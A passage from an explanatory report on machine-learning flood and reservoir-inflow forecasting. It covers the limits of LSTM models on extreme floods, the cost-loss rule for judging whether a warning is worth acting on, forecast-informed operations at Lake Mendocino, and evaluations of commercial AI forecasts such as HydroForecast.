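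They then replaced the rain on 201 wet days in 25 of the basins with storms that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs produced was 60 millimetres a day, in response to 304 millimetres of rain. Even 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days did not produce a higher flow. In the three basins with the most runoff, the 300-year storm had 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the predicted peak was only 6% higher. Hydrologists expect the peak to grow by a larger percentage than the rain, because the ground fills with water and a growing share of the rain runs off.

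Tanh squeezing is only part of the cause. In the one-day storms, many memory cells were still well below their limit because the input gate had blocked much of the extreme rain from entering or the forget gate had discarded what was already stored.

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in publicly released weights from the family of models behind Google's first version. The researchers simulated storms up to ten times the largest in the record, and only 35 of the 526 millimetres of added rain, or 7%, became river flow. The simulated soil could hold only 320 millimetres, so much more should have run off. However, the researchers had to invent some of the model's inputs and describe the basin largely with average values. The result raises concern about the network but does not measure how Flood Hub would respond to a real storm.

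The ceiling matters most on small, steep rivers. The five-year flood at Straimont was about 27 millimetres a day, well under the Swiss networks' ceiling, and floods on large lowland rivers are usually even smaller relative to the area they drain. The ceiling therefore probably explains few of the rare floods that learned models miss on large rivers, where smoothing and the shortage of examples are more likely causes.

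#### How far the ceiling can be raised

Larger networks and more varied training data help, but not enough. Baste and colleagues tested both, and the table gives the results in millimetres a day.

| Network | Theoretical limit | Highest flow produced | Largest flood in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss rivers | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss rivers | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US rivers | 194 | 110 | 299 |

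Google's version 2 has more cells, far more rivers and a different output layer, so its limit could be much higher, but its developers do not report one.

Another approach is to train the network on synthetic extreme storms. *Integration of Generated Weather Data into LSTM-Training* (Reis and Dolich, 2026) tested this on 169 German basins. The added samples raised the highest flow the network could predict, but its predictions still levelled off under heavier rain. Training also requires a flow for each synthetic storm, and because no gauge has measured one, the method used to estimate the flows limits the network's accuracy.

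Hybrid models avoid the ceiling. Baste and colleagues tested one in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional river model, which then calculates the flow. Its predicted peaks rose by 51% between the 50-year and 300-year storms in the three basins where the plain LSTM's rose by 6%. But it did slightly worse than the plain LSTM on ordinary flows, with a median NSE of 0.79, and made larger errors on observed peaks. Its response was also roughly proportional to the rain, so it too may understate the largest floods.

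The hybrids' advantage is smaller in tests on real floods. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) kept the most extreme American floods out of the training data and found the hybrid only slightly better than the LSTM on them. A related hybrid passed the extreme-rain test in *HydroTuring*, but in another test it produced 10,040 millimetres of runoff from 8,686 millimetres of rain.

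### Dams, canals and diversions

The same storm can produce very different floods below a dam, depending on how full the reservoir is. If 800 cubic metres per second flow in and the operator releases 300, a reservoir with room for 50 million cubic metres can hold back the difference for about 28 hours. If the reservoir is already full, all 800 continue to the town downstream. A model that has only weather and fixed basin features would give the same forecast in both cases, because the rain and the basin are identical.

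Google's model receives the total volume of the reservoirs in a basin but not how full they are or what the operators plan. With a flow record from below the dam, a neural network can at least learn the operators' usual habits. Ungauged rivers have no such record, which may be why version 2 improved less on those with large lakes and reservoirs. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the river model, not the new weather data.

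Conventional models also simulate human water use poorly. *HydroTuring* simulated the withdrawal of 380 millimetres of water from a basin over ten years. Of the 27 models it could score, 20 showed no change. It could not score the LSTM, which outputs only river flow.

Learned models may still forecast poorly even when they are given the operators' plans. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, tested four learned models on a simulated coastal canal network, giving them future rain, sea level, and gate and pump settings. A simulator can rerun the same flood with one thing changed, which is impossible on a real river, so the researchers could check whether each model responded correctly. The models reproduced 70% to 97% of the effect of extra rain but missed both the effect of changing the gates and pumps and the way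 a storm surge travels inland.

One plausible reason is that operators usually open gates because the water is already high. A model trained on such records may learn to associate open gates with high water, rather than learn that opening them lowers it. Training on simulated runs in which the gates move independently of the water level could help. The result comes from a simulated network, so it shows a weakness to check for on real canals but not how common it is.

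### Lost gauges

A flood can wash a gauge away, bury it in silt or cut its power. Losing a gauge harms a forecast more when the forecast relies heavily on live readings. Saint-Fleur and colleagues found that recent flow readings helped most in forecasts one day ahead, raising the NSE of the LSTM by 8% to 12% and that of a conventional model by up to 22%. The benefit shrank quickly at longer lead times on the American rivers but lasted longer on the slower French ones.

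A model that never uses live readings is unaffected when gauges fail, but its forecasts are less accurate the rest of the time. At one day ahead, the LSTM without readings did worse on 20% of the American rivers than assuming that the flow would stay the same, even though it was given the actual rainfall. For most services, the better choice is therefore to use the readings and train the model to work when they are missing. A model trained with random gaps may still do badly in a real flood, because gauges are most likely to fail when the water is highest and several may fail at once.

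### Which errors a user can see coming

Forecasters usually have some warning that a weather forecast may be wrong, because successive forecasts disagree, as they did before Storm Henk, or because only half the ensemble shows a flood. However, the ensemble's spread is often too narrow, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasters can also easily notice a missing gauge reading or weather feed, provided that the system flags it instead of filling the gap without telling them.

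Users usually can't detect the other errors from the forecast itself. A smoothed forecast looks like a forecast of a moderate flood, and a forecast near the LSTM's ceiling looks like any other large number. The forecast doesn't show that an upstream reservoir is full, even though the dam is on the map, or that the network has learned to correct for errors in the wrong weather data.

A model can score well on past data and still make these errors. Zheng and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy on their simulated network, but one often predicted a lower peak when they added rain. Both had passed the kind of check that can be done with records from a real river.

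A flood service can find some silent errors by testing its model. It can double the rain in a past storm and check whether the predicted flow rises by a sensible amount, or compare the model's largest forecast with the largest flood on record. Smoothing and the ceiling both lower predictions, so if the weather forecast predicts 300 millimetres of rain over a small, steep basin and the river model gives a flow close to the highest it has ever produced, the forecaster should prepare for a considerably larger flood.

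## How accurate a forecast must be to be worth acting on

A forecast that is often wrong can still be worth acting on if acting is cheap and the flood would be expensive. For example, a 5% chance of flooding easily justifies paying 20 euros to move a car worth 10,000 euros from a riverside to a garage for the night. It would not justify closing a factory for a day, at a cost of 50,000 euros, to save stock worth 200,000. Meteorologists use the rule that acting is worthwhile when the probability of flooding exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent.

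### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that an action costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ if the flood comes, and that the probability of the flood is $p$. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens. Not acting costs $L$ if the flood comes and nothing otherwise, which is $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper in the long run when $C < pL$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction on the right, called the cost-loss ratio, is 0.002 for the car and 0.25 for the factory. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces the model to the early twentieth century and lists ratios that researchers have calculated for real users: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He expects low ratios to be more common than high ones.

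The rule assumes a single yes-or-no action that gives full protection at a known cost, but the assumption of full protection is easy to relax. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, split the damage into a part that a warning can prevent and a part that it can't. The unpreventable part is the same whether or not people act, so $L$ becomes the preventable loss alone. If sandbags cost 500 euros and prevent 5,000 euros of a possible 20,000 in damage, the ratio is 0.1, not the 0.025 that the total damage would give. If half the residents never hear the warning, the loss prevented halves and the ratio doubles, unless the cost falls too.

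The assumption that costs are known is harder to meet. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles, found that estimated benefits span several orders of magnitude even within narrow subsectors. Verkade and Werner left out deaths because their method covers only direct property damage.

Decisions also often come in stages, and people are more averse to large losses than a calculation of average costs assumes. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, replaced the simple model with one that can represent both. A household that a flood would ruin should act at a probability below its cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Repeated false alarms are a reason to wait for a higher probability before warning, because people stop responding. *Assessing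 the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for that loss of trust and for losses that build up over successive events, and its estimate of the forecasts' value depends heavily on how it assumes those losses build up.

### What the warnings for 1,000 gauges are worth

In the example of 1,000 gauges, there were 200 floods in a year and 250 warnings, of which 100 were hits. Suppose each gauge represents a town that decides once a year whether to protect itself. Protection costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 if a flood occurs, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.2.

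| Strategy | Towns that act | Cost of acting | Flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Follow the warnings | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Perfect foresight | 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

Following the warnings saves 500 compared with the best strategy that needs no forecast. Perfect foresight would save 1,600. The warnings therefore capture 500/1,600, or 31%, of the possible gain. Meteorologists call this share the relative economic value:

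$$V = \frac{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{no forecast}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each $E$ is the expense of a strategy, and $E_{\text{no forecast}}$ is the cheaper of always acting and never acting.

No other town would get a value above 31% from these warnings. Richardson shows that the value is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the frequency of the event, which is 0.2 here. For those users, the value equals the recall minus the false-alarm rate, or 50% minus 19%.

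The warnings help only towns with a ratio between 0.13 and 0.40. After a warning the chance of a flood is 40%, so a town with a ratio above 0.40 should not act even when warned. Without a warning the chance is still 100 in 750, or 13%, so a town with a ratio below 0.13 should protect itself every year, whatever the forecast.

The same arithmetic shows which of two versions with the same F1 score is cheaper for a given town. The version with 40% recall and 50% precision issued 160 warnings instead of 250. It saves the cost of 90 actions but leaves towns unprotected in 20 more floods. It is therefore cheaper for towns where the cost of acting is more than 20/90, or about 0.22, of the loss that acting prevents, and more expensive for towns below that ratio.

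### One decision a year or one a day

Deciding once a year makes sense for protection that lasts a whole flood season, such as a rented barrier. But people mostly use flood forecasts for shorter actions, such as moving cattle, which they decide on day by day. If each flood and each warning lasts one day, the 1,000 towns make 365,000 decisions a year.

For a town with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, the warnings are worth exactly as much as before. Never acting costs 2,000, following the warnings costs 1,500 and perfect foresight would cost 400. Acting every day would now cost 730,000, so almost no town would choose it. The chance of a flood on a day without a warning is about 1 in 3,650, so the lower limit of the useful range falls from 0.13 to roughly 0.0003, while the upper limit stays at 0.40.

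Towns with low cost-loss ratios gain most from deciding daily instead of once a year. A town with a ratio of 0.05 that decides once a year should protect itself every year. If it decides daily, acting on the warnings gives it 46% of the possible gain. Verkade and Werner left the strategy of always acting out of their flood study for this reason.

Without that strategy, the value depends only on recall, precision and the cost-loss ratio $a = C/L$:

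$$V = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - a/\text{precision}}{1 - a}$$

Acting on warnings pays only when $a$ is below the precision, because otherwise $V$ is not positive. Recall then limits the size of the gain.

Using strict rules, Li and colleagues found that version 1 of Google's model had a precision of 7% for ten-year floods. At that precision, acting on a warning is worthwhile only if it costs less than 7% of the loss it would prevent, which rules out closing a factory but not moving a car. For 100-year floods, the precision was 1%, so the cost must be below 1% of the loss.

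### Why a probability serves more people than a warning

A single warning has one precision, so it is worth acting on only for users whose cost-loss ratio is below that precision. If the service publishes a probability instead, each user can apply the cost-loss rule with their own ratio, so the car owner would act at 1% and the factory manager at 25%.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that probabilities from an ensemble had value for a wider range of users than a single forecast. For unusual warmth one day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble probabilities had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

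Verkade and Werner tested the idea on the flood-prone White Cart Water, which drains 106 square kilometres into southern Glasgow and responds to rain in about three hours. They reran the Scottish flood agency's forecasting system four times a day over nearly eleven years, producing 15,872 forecasts. On 15 of those occasions, the river was due to be above flood level three hours later. They turned each forecast water level into a probability using the size of the system's past errors. Their counts can be used to calculate the value of each warning rule for users with three different ratios.

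| Warn when | Hits | False alarms | Value at ratio 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast level is above flood level | 6 | 2 | 39% | 27% | 9% |
| Probability is at least 10% | 15 | 17 | 87% | −13% | −164% |
| Probability is at least 30% | 13 | 6 | 82% | 47% | −7% |
| Probability is at least 60% | 8 | 2 | 52% | 40% | 22% |

Different users do best with different rules for when to act on a forecast, and a rule that suits one can leave another worse off than having no warnings at all. An official review of England's 2007 floods suggested considering warnings at a lower probability, and Verkade and Werner replied that this may not suit everyone.

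The figures overstate the system's value for two reasons. The system was given the rain that actually fell rather than a rain forecast, as in many hydrological tests. The table also uses the rule that worked best in hindsight, which gives what CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* calls potential value. Someone who has to choose a rule from past records and apply it to future floods may get less value.

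Some of the gain from probabilistic forecasts is possible without probabilities. On the White Cart, each probability came from a single forecast level, so warning at a level somewhat below the flood mark could bring the same benefit, as Verkade and Werner acknowledge. A service with a single-value model such as ECMWF's AIFL could do this today if it has a flow record to set the level from. But past errors give only an average uncertainty, and some days are much harder to forecast than others. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* found users who gained from an ensemble but would gain nothing from a single forecast, even if it were converted into probabilities. Taccari and colleagues plan to add probabilities to AIFL.

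Users with a low cost-loss ratio, for whom protection is cheap relative to the loss it could prevent, need very good probabilities. A 50-member ensemble cannot show a chance between zero and 2%, so a user with a ratio of 0.01 can't rely on it to decide when to act. Richardson found that for rare events such users could benefit from several hundred members. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI weather models struggled to provide value for rainfall extremes at ratios below 0.01. Flood warnings ought to be most useful when protection is cheap and the possible losses are very large, and ratios in those cases are often in that range.

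#### Checking that 20% means 20%

The cost-loss rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, floods follow about 20% of the forecasts that give a 20% chance. Forecasters can check this by grouping past forecasts by stated probability and counting the floods in each group. Verkade and Werner did not do this, but their counts for the White Cart allow a rough check.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Floods that followed | Share |
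|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 15,840 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| 30% to 60% | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 60% to 80% | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 80% to 100% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The shares are about right, but one more or one fewer flood would change the last share by 25 percentage points. Checking the accuracy of a 20% forecast to within eight percentage points takes about 100 such forecasts, and eleven years on this river produced only 32 forecasts of 10% or more.

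Developers whose systems cover thousands of rivers can pool them to get enough cases to check forecast probabilities, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out. If floods follow 35% of the "20%" forecasts in wet basins and 5% in dry ones, the average can still be 20%, even though the forecasts are wrong in both. Checking each climate and lead time separately would catch most of these errors.

Richardson describes a simple correction for forecasts that fail the check, which is to relabel them. If floods follow only one in ten forecasts of 20%, the service should publish those forecasts as 10%. An ungauged river has no record to relabel from, so the correction has to come from rivers elsewhere.

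Calibration alone does not make a flood forecast useful, because the probabilities also have to rise before floods and stay low otherwise. A service that gave a 1 in 1,825 chance of a five-year flood every day would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to act. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) compared conventional and machine-learning weather models and found that good forecast calibration did not reliably carry over to the decisions based on it, and that the ranking of the models changed with the task.

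### Lead time changes both sides of the rule

Flood forecasts are usually less certain at longer lead times, but acting earlier can make protection cheaper or prevent more damage. As lead time increases, the forecast probability of a flood and the ratio of protection cost to prevented loss may therefore both fall.

Verkade and Werner estimated that flooding on the White Cart would cause about £395,000 of damage a year without warnings. Perfect forecasts one hour ahead would prevent 2% of it, because residents could rescue little in that time. Four hours would prevent 9%, and five hours 11%. A sixth hour would add nothing, because it wouldn't let people save any more kinds of household goods.

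With the real, imperfect forecasts, five-hour warnings gave the lowest total cost for users with ratios up to 0.8. Users with higher ratios did best with one-hour warnings, which had no false alarms. Six-hour warnings were worse than five-hour ones because they had more errors and brought no extra savings. The exact ranking is uncertain because the five-hour forecasts had more hits than the three-hour ones, which must be partly luck.

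The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast, which most people have. Suppose a farmer keeps a herd on a flood plain. Five days ahead, moving the animals with the farm's own trailer costs 500 euros and saves 10,000 if it floods. One day ahead, the farmer has to hire lorries for 2,000 euros and can save only 8,000. Moving early costs 5% of what it would save, so under the simple rule a 10% chance of flooding seems to justify moving at once.

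But suppose the forecast one day ahead will be nearly certain. Waiting for it costs the farmer 4,000 euros if there is a flood, half for the lorries and half for the animals left behind, and nothing if there isn't. At a 10% chance of a flood, waiting costs 400 euros on average, less than the 500 euros for acting early. Acting early is cheaper only when the chance is above 12.5%, two and a half times the threshold in the simple rule. The threshold falls back towards 5% if the last-minute forecast is poor, or if no lorries are available once every farm in the valley wants one.

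A longer forecast is therefore worth having only if people can use the extra days. The six-day gain that Cohen and colleagues report for version 2 would help this farmer a great deal if the probabilities were sound, but it would do little for a household that can only move belongings upstairs.

### Reliable for which decision?

Google's researchers call version 1 reliable, and Li and colleagues call its error rates alarming. Neither description has a definite meaning without a specific action, its cost and the loss it prevents. Under Google's scoring rules, version 1 reached a precision of 32% for ten-year floods. That is too low to justify closing a factory if closing costs 40% of the loss it prevents, but a precision of 7% is ample for moving a car, which costs very little compared with the damage it prevents.

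The formula for the value of daily warnings converts both sides' scores to the same units. Recall is 34% under Google's rules and 6% under the strict ones.

| Cost-loss ratio | Value, Google's rules | Value, strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 26% | −3% |
| 0.2 | 16% | −14% |
| 0.4 | −14% | −47% |

Under either set of rules, users with a cost-loss ratio above 0.32 should not act on the warnings alone, and users with a ratio below 0.07 do better acting on them than ignoring them. The two sides should therefore disagree only about ratios between 0.07 and 0.32, though that range probably includes many costly public measures.

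The two sides still disagree about how much the warnings help with low-cost actions. Under the strict rules, the car owner should respond to every warning but will still lose the car in 94% of ten-year floods. The owner is no worse off than with no warnings, unless they take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety and stop watching the river, a danger the cost-loss model leaves out.

Knowing which action a warning will prompt also helps in choosing between Google's two-day window and the strict same-day rule. A warning that comes two days early still saves cattle that stay on high ground for a week, but a family that leaves for one night needs the right day. The counting window should therefore match how long the protection lasts, and the true value for the farmer probably lies somewhere between the two columns.

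A flood threshold such as the ten-year flow doesn't measure damage, so a service that checks its forecasts only against river flow would miss some impacts. *Operational forecasting and warning systems for flood, water scarcity and multi-hazards* (Svatoš, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 years of Swedish records of flooded roads and fire-service call-outs with the national weather service's warning method. The method explained only 26% of the reported impacts, and 43% after the researchers removed minor and isolated ones. Adding runoff from a model with time steps shorter than a day raised the share to 54%.

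All of these figures for version 1 describe nowcasts, which leave no time to act, and pool thousands of rivers. The values for a real five-day warning are probably lower on average, and much higher on some rivers than on others. Version 2 has no such figures, and users can't tell from its Nash-Sutcliffe scores whether a five-day warning justifies moving a herd. Nearing, one of Google's developers, also co-authored *A user-relevant approach to the verification of flood forecasts* (Alwahshat, Bertini and colleagues, 2025), which addresses how to score forecasts by what their users need.

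## Reservoirs and canals

Dam operators make a decision on every forecast, even if they keep the gates closed. If a reservoir is nearly full and a large storm is forecast in four days, operators who release water may leave farms and towns short in summer if the storm misses the basin. If they hold the water and the storm arrives, the reservoir may fill, and they then have to send the flood down the spillway when the river below is already high.

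Under older American rules, operators don't face this choice because releases don't depend on forecasts. For decades, the US Army Corps of Engineers ran Lake Mendocino in northern California by a guide curve, which sets the normal storage limit for each date. The lake holds 143.7 million cubic metres up to its spillway, but the winter limit was 84.4 million, which kept 59.3 million empty for floods. When a storm pushed the lake above the curve, operators had to release the surplus "regardless of the upcoming weather", Nick Malasavage of the Corps told Scripps Institution of Oceanography. In a dry year, that water might come from the only big storm of the winter.

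### From flow errors to volume errors

A lake accumulates whatever flows into it, so a steady error in the flow forecast becomes a growing error in volume. If the inflow is 100 cubic metres per second above the forecast for 24 hours, the lake receives 8.64 million cubic metres more than the operators planned for. That is 15% of the winter flood space at Lake Mendocino. The basin above the lake covers only 272 square kilometres, so a rain forecast 32 millimetres too low would cause this error if all the extra rain ran off.

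A flood forecast can be wrong about the height of the peak, its timing or the total volume. The table gives invented daily flows, in cubic metres per second, for a flood and for three forecasts of it.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Volume (million m³) | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured flow | 100 | 500 | 200 | 69 | |
| Forecast with a low peak | 200 | 350 | 250 | 69 | 0.60 |
| Forecast with a late peak | 100 | 200 | 500 | 69 | −1.08 |
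| Forecast with too little water | 50 | 500 | 50 | 52 | 0.71 |

Operators who rely on either of the first two forecasts would free the right amount of storage. The third forecast has the best Nash-Sutcliffe score because it gets the peak day exactly right, but operators who rely on it would free 17 million cubic metres too little.

The volume of the inflow matters most while the lake has room. Once the lake is nearly full, the operators can't hold back the peak, so its height and timing determine what happens downstream. Timing also matters when they are releasing water to make room. Releasing 14.4 million cubic metres over five days takes an average of 33 cubic metres per second, and if the storm comes a day early, 2.9 million cubic metres are still in the lake.

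For water supply, a storm that arrives a day later than forecast is nearly as good as one on time, but a forecast storm that never comes can leave a reservoir short if operators have already released water to make room for it. Hydropower companies care most about the next day's flow. *Flow Forecasting on New England's Great River Hydro* (Bracken, Son and colleagues, 2026) explains that the next day's volume largely determines how much electricity the company can offer in the day-ahead market.

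In *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020) measured the errors of real inflow forecasts in the cool seasons of 2005 to 2017. They concluded that forecasts one to five days ahead matter most at Lake Mendocino, given the limits on releases and the time water takes to travel downstream.

| Forecast | R² | Typical error (million m³) |
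|---|---|---|
| Inflow on the first day | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Inflow on the third day | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Inflow on the fifth day | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Total inflow over five days | 0.83 | 1.93 |

Relative to its natural variation, the five-day total is about as predictable as the first day's inflow, partly because rain that falls a day early or late still counts towards the total. But a forecast that was too low on one day tended to be too low on the next, so the daily errors only partly cancelled. If they had been independent, the typical five-day error would have been about 1.3 million cubic metres instead of 1.9 million.

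Those averages include many dry days. Forecasts of inflows above the two-year level were generally too low. The researchers estimated that the five-day inflow forecast was 12 million cubic metres too low in January 2008, when the error in the rain forecast was largest.

### Rules that let operators use forecasts

Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) let operators depart from the guide curve within set limits. Operators may keep extra water when the forecast is dry, and they release it before a storm arrives.

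A presentation to CWEMF (2025), a California forum for water modellers, sets out one way to calculate the release. It starts from an ensemble of inflow forecasts. For ensemble member $n$ and a lead time of $l$ days, the release needed per day is

$$R_{l,n} = \frac{I_{l,n} + S - S_{\text{top}}}{l}$$

where $I_{l,n}$ is the forecast inflow over those days, $S$ is the water now in the lake and $S_{\text{top}}$ is the most the rules allow. A program sorts the results for each lead time and ignores a share of the largest ones. In the presentation's example, it ignores none at one or two days, 10% at three days, 40% at five and 80% at seven. It then takes the largest release left at any lead time, up to what the river downstream can carry.

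Suppose the limit is 100 million cubic metres, the lake holds 95 million and the ensemble has ten members. The wettest member forecasts an inflow of 8 million within two days, so the operators would have to release 3 million in that time, or 17 cubic metres per second. For five days ahead, the program ignores the four wettest members. The next wettest forecasts an inflow of 20 million, so the operators would have to release 15 million over the five days, or 35 cubic metres per second. The program therefore recommends the second rate.

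The rule allows more risk at longer lead times because the operators can still increase the release the next day. This works only if they can release the extra stored water in time. The presentation therefore bases the amount of extra storage partly on how much water the river downstream could carry away in five days.

At Lake Mendocino, extra winter storage is limited to 14.4 million cubic metres, about a quarter of the flood space. According to Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, the Corps's operators keep full control and authority.

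### What the official assessments found

Jasperse and colleagues simulated four forecast-based rules for Lake Mendocino. All four raised the median storage on 10 May, at the start of the dry season.

| Rule | Increase in median storage on 10 May |
|---|---|
| Guide curve with extra storage, 15-day ensemble | 15% |
| Same, with more storage allowed from mid-February | 20% |
| Adjustable guide curve, single five-day forecast | 18% |
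| No guide curve, 15-day ensemble | 27% |

The rule based on a single five-day forecast did nearly as well as the second rule, which the project's steering committee preferred partly because it uses the forecast's uncertainty. The last rule gained the most but leaves the least room for error. It would let the lake rise to within three feet of the emergency spillway, according to *Reservoir Management Tools* by CW3E, the Scripps research centre that co-leads the programme.

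The researchers found no significant change in flood damage to buildings under any of the rules, but fewer people at risk along much of the river. They estimated that the preferred rule would provide $9.4 million a year in benefits, though none for hydropower.

The Corps began using forecasts at Lake Mendocino on a trial basis in the 2019 water year. In 2020, the third driest in 127 years, it kept an extra 13.6 million cubic metres, which raised storage at the end of winter by 19%. Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* suggests that this water probably stopped the lake from running dry in October 2021. The Corps made the approach permanent in October 2025 and stored 20% more water in the first year. Sonoma Water, which supplies 600,000 people, puts the total saved at Lake Mendocino and Lake Sonoma since 2014 at 160 million cubic metres, about three years of its deliveries.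 Sonoma Water is a partner in the programme, and the savings depend on an estimate of how much water would have been stored under the old rules.

The assessment used simulations to test whether existing forecasts were good enough to let reservoirs store more water without raising flood risk. It doesn't set a minimum score that a forecast must reach, but the researchers propose looser rules only after agreed measures of forecast skill improve.

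They report a hit rate of 0.97 for forecasts of less than an inch of rain a day, but that is easy to reach when most days are dry. Operators who are holding extra water need to know how often heavy rain followed a dry forecast.

The forecasts behind these results came from the California Nevada River Forecast Center, not from a learned river model. The centre's forecasters beat learned models at 50 locations, and at Lake Mendocino their daily rain forecasts were substantially better than an automated ensemble's for the first four days. A learned model would also have to keep up with these forecasters. Preliminary results in a Cornell University poster, *Assessing a Decade of Progress* (2026), suggest that the centre's ensemble forecasts of high flows have improved since 2014, by an amount that depends on the lead time and the measure.

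#### Whether other dams can do the same

Jasperse and colleagues warn that their conclusions apply only to Lake Mendocino. Its floods come almost entirely from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can track across the Pacific for days. U.S. rain forecasts are also most accurate along the West Coast in the cool season. Where thunderstorms cause the floods, the same rule might have to allow much less extra storage.

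A dam's design can also limit how operators use a forecast. The California Department of Water Resources' *New Report Shows Implementation of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations at Lake Oroville* describes a 2025 assessment of two larger reservoirs, with flood protection as the main goal. One of these, New Bullards Bar, needs a second spillway to get the full benefit. Its gates would be 9.6 metres lower than the present ones, so operators could release water before a storm. The local agency still needs funding for the spillway.

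Operators at Prado Dam in southern California have used forecasts since February 2025 to hold the water up to three feet higher, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*. Scripps Institution of Oceanography expects this to add 5 to 7 million cubic metres a year to local groundwater.

Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Reservoir management system could save California $150 Million every year* (2026) extends the estimate to 20 large reservoirs, with a possible gain of about 390 million cubic metres a year, or 1.6% of their capacity. The researchers belong to the centre that co-leads the programme. They recommend studying each reservoir separately, including the costs.

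### Learned inflow forecasts at dams

Most published accounts of machine-learning inflow forecasts in use come from Upstream Tech, an American company that sells a model called HydroForecast. The best evidence for the model comes from a competition organised by the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams across the American West, and a group of hydropower operators. They compared ten-day forecasts every day for a year.

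The Department of the Interior's *Data Driven Streamflow Forecasting* (2024) reports that numerous AI methods beat the benchmark forecasts in a contest, which Upstream Tech won. The forecasters submitted their predictions before anyone knew the outcome, and an outside research institute, RTI International, scored them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Streamflow Forecast Rodeo* confirms this for the public part of the contest.

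*HydroForecast outperforms the competition* (Moutenot, 2025), the company's account, reports that HydroForecast won 23 of 25 categories across 19 sites, while the other entrants' AI models did worse than traditional methods. The Department's account differs, perhaps because it also covers the public contest that ran alongside the industry one. The categories included high flows, but neither account gives hits, misses or false alarms for floods.

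Reclamation then began its own trial under a $680,000 contract (Yachnin, 2025, *Reclamation taps AI in bid to improve water forecasts*). *Integration and Evaluation of Operational Machine Learning Hydrological Forecasts in Reclamation Regions* (Read, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a poster by company and agency staff, reports that forecasts are running at 20 sites in 13 basins. The evaluation will take two years, so Reclamation is unlikely to reach a verdict before late 2027.

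#### The storms of December 2025

In December 2025, a series of atmospheric rivers brought record floods to the Pacific Northwest after months of drought. *HydroForecast provides critical decision support during a month of historic atmospheric rivers* (Johnson, 2026), written for the company that makes HydroForecast, reports that the system gave warning at an unnamed customer site nine days before the first peak, four days earlier than the official forecast centre. Its predicted peak was also closer to the actual one by about 23 cubic metres per second. Over the first two peaks, the difference between the forecasts was 18.5 million cubic metres, more than the extra storage allowed at Lake Mendocino.

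These would be large gains, but the company chose the sites and doesn't say how many false alarms it gave. A system that often forecasts floods ten days ahead will get some right even if many of its forecasts are wrong. The company's hydrologists also monitored every model run and helped operators interpret the forecasts, so the account doesn't show how operators would have done with the model alone.

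The claims about Reclamation's own dams also vary. Upstream Tech's *Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation* (2026) reports that forecasts for reservoirs "like" Bumping and Rimrock in Washington State showed inflows above storage capacity a week ahead. The poster the company wrote with agency staff reports this for only one site. It also says that two weather models predicted too little rain while two others came closer, so the warning depended partly on the choice of weather forecast. Reclamation does not appear to have published its own assessment of these storms.

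#### An independent test in New England

Bracken and colleagues, at two US national laboratories, independently tested a commercial AI forecast, though they don't name the product. From July 2023 to May 2025, at three dams on the Connecticut River, they compared it with a conventional commercial forecast and the dam company's own forecast, which combines official river forecasts with the judgment of the company's operators. The table gives the NSE for the next day's inflow, with the average error in volume in brackets.

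| Dam | Conventional forecast | AI forecast | Company's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilder | 0.72 (−8%) | 0.83 (0%) | 0.88 (−10%) |
| Bellows Falls | 0.55 (0%) | 0.91 (+1%) | 0.85 (−10%) |
| Vernon | 0.81 (−11%) | 0.89 (+2%) | 0.89 (−11%) |

The AI forecast was clearly better than the conventional one. It roughly matched the company's forecast on NSE but had almost no bias, while the company's forecast was about 10% too low at every dam. Low bias is an advantage for a bid that depends on the next day's volume. However, the company could remove much of its steady bias by scaling its forecasts up, and they correlated with the measured inflow about as well as the AI forecasts did.

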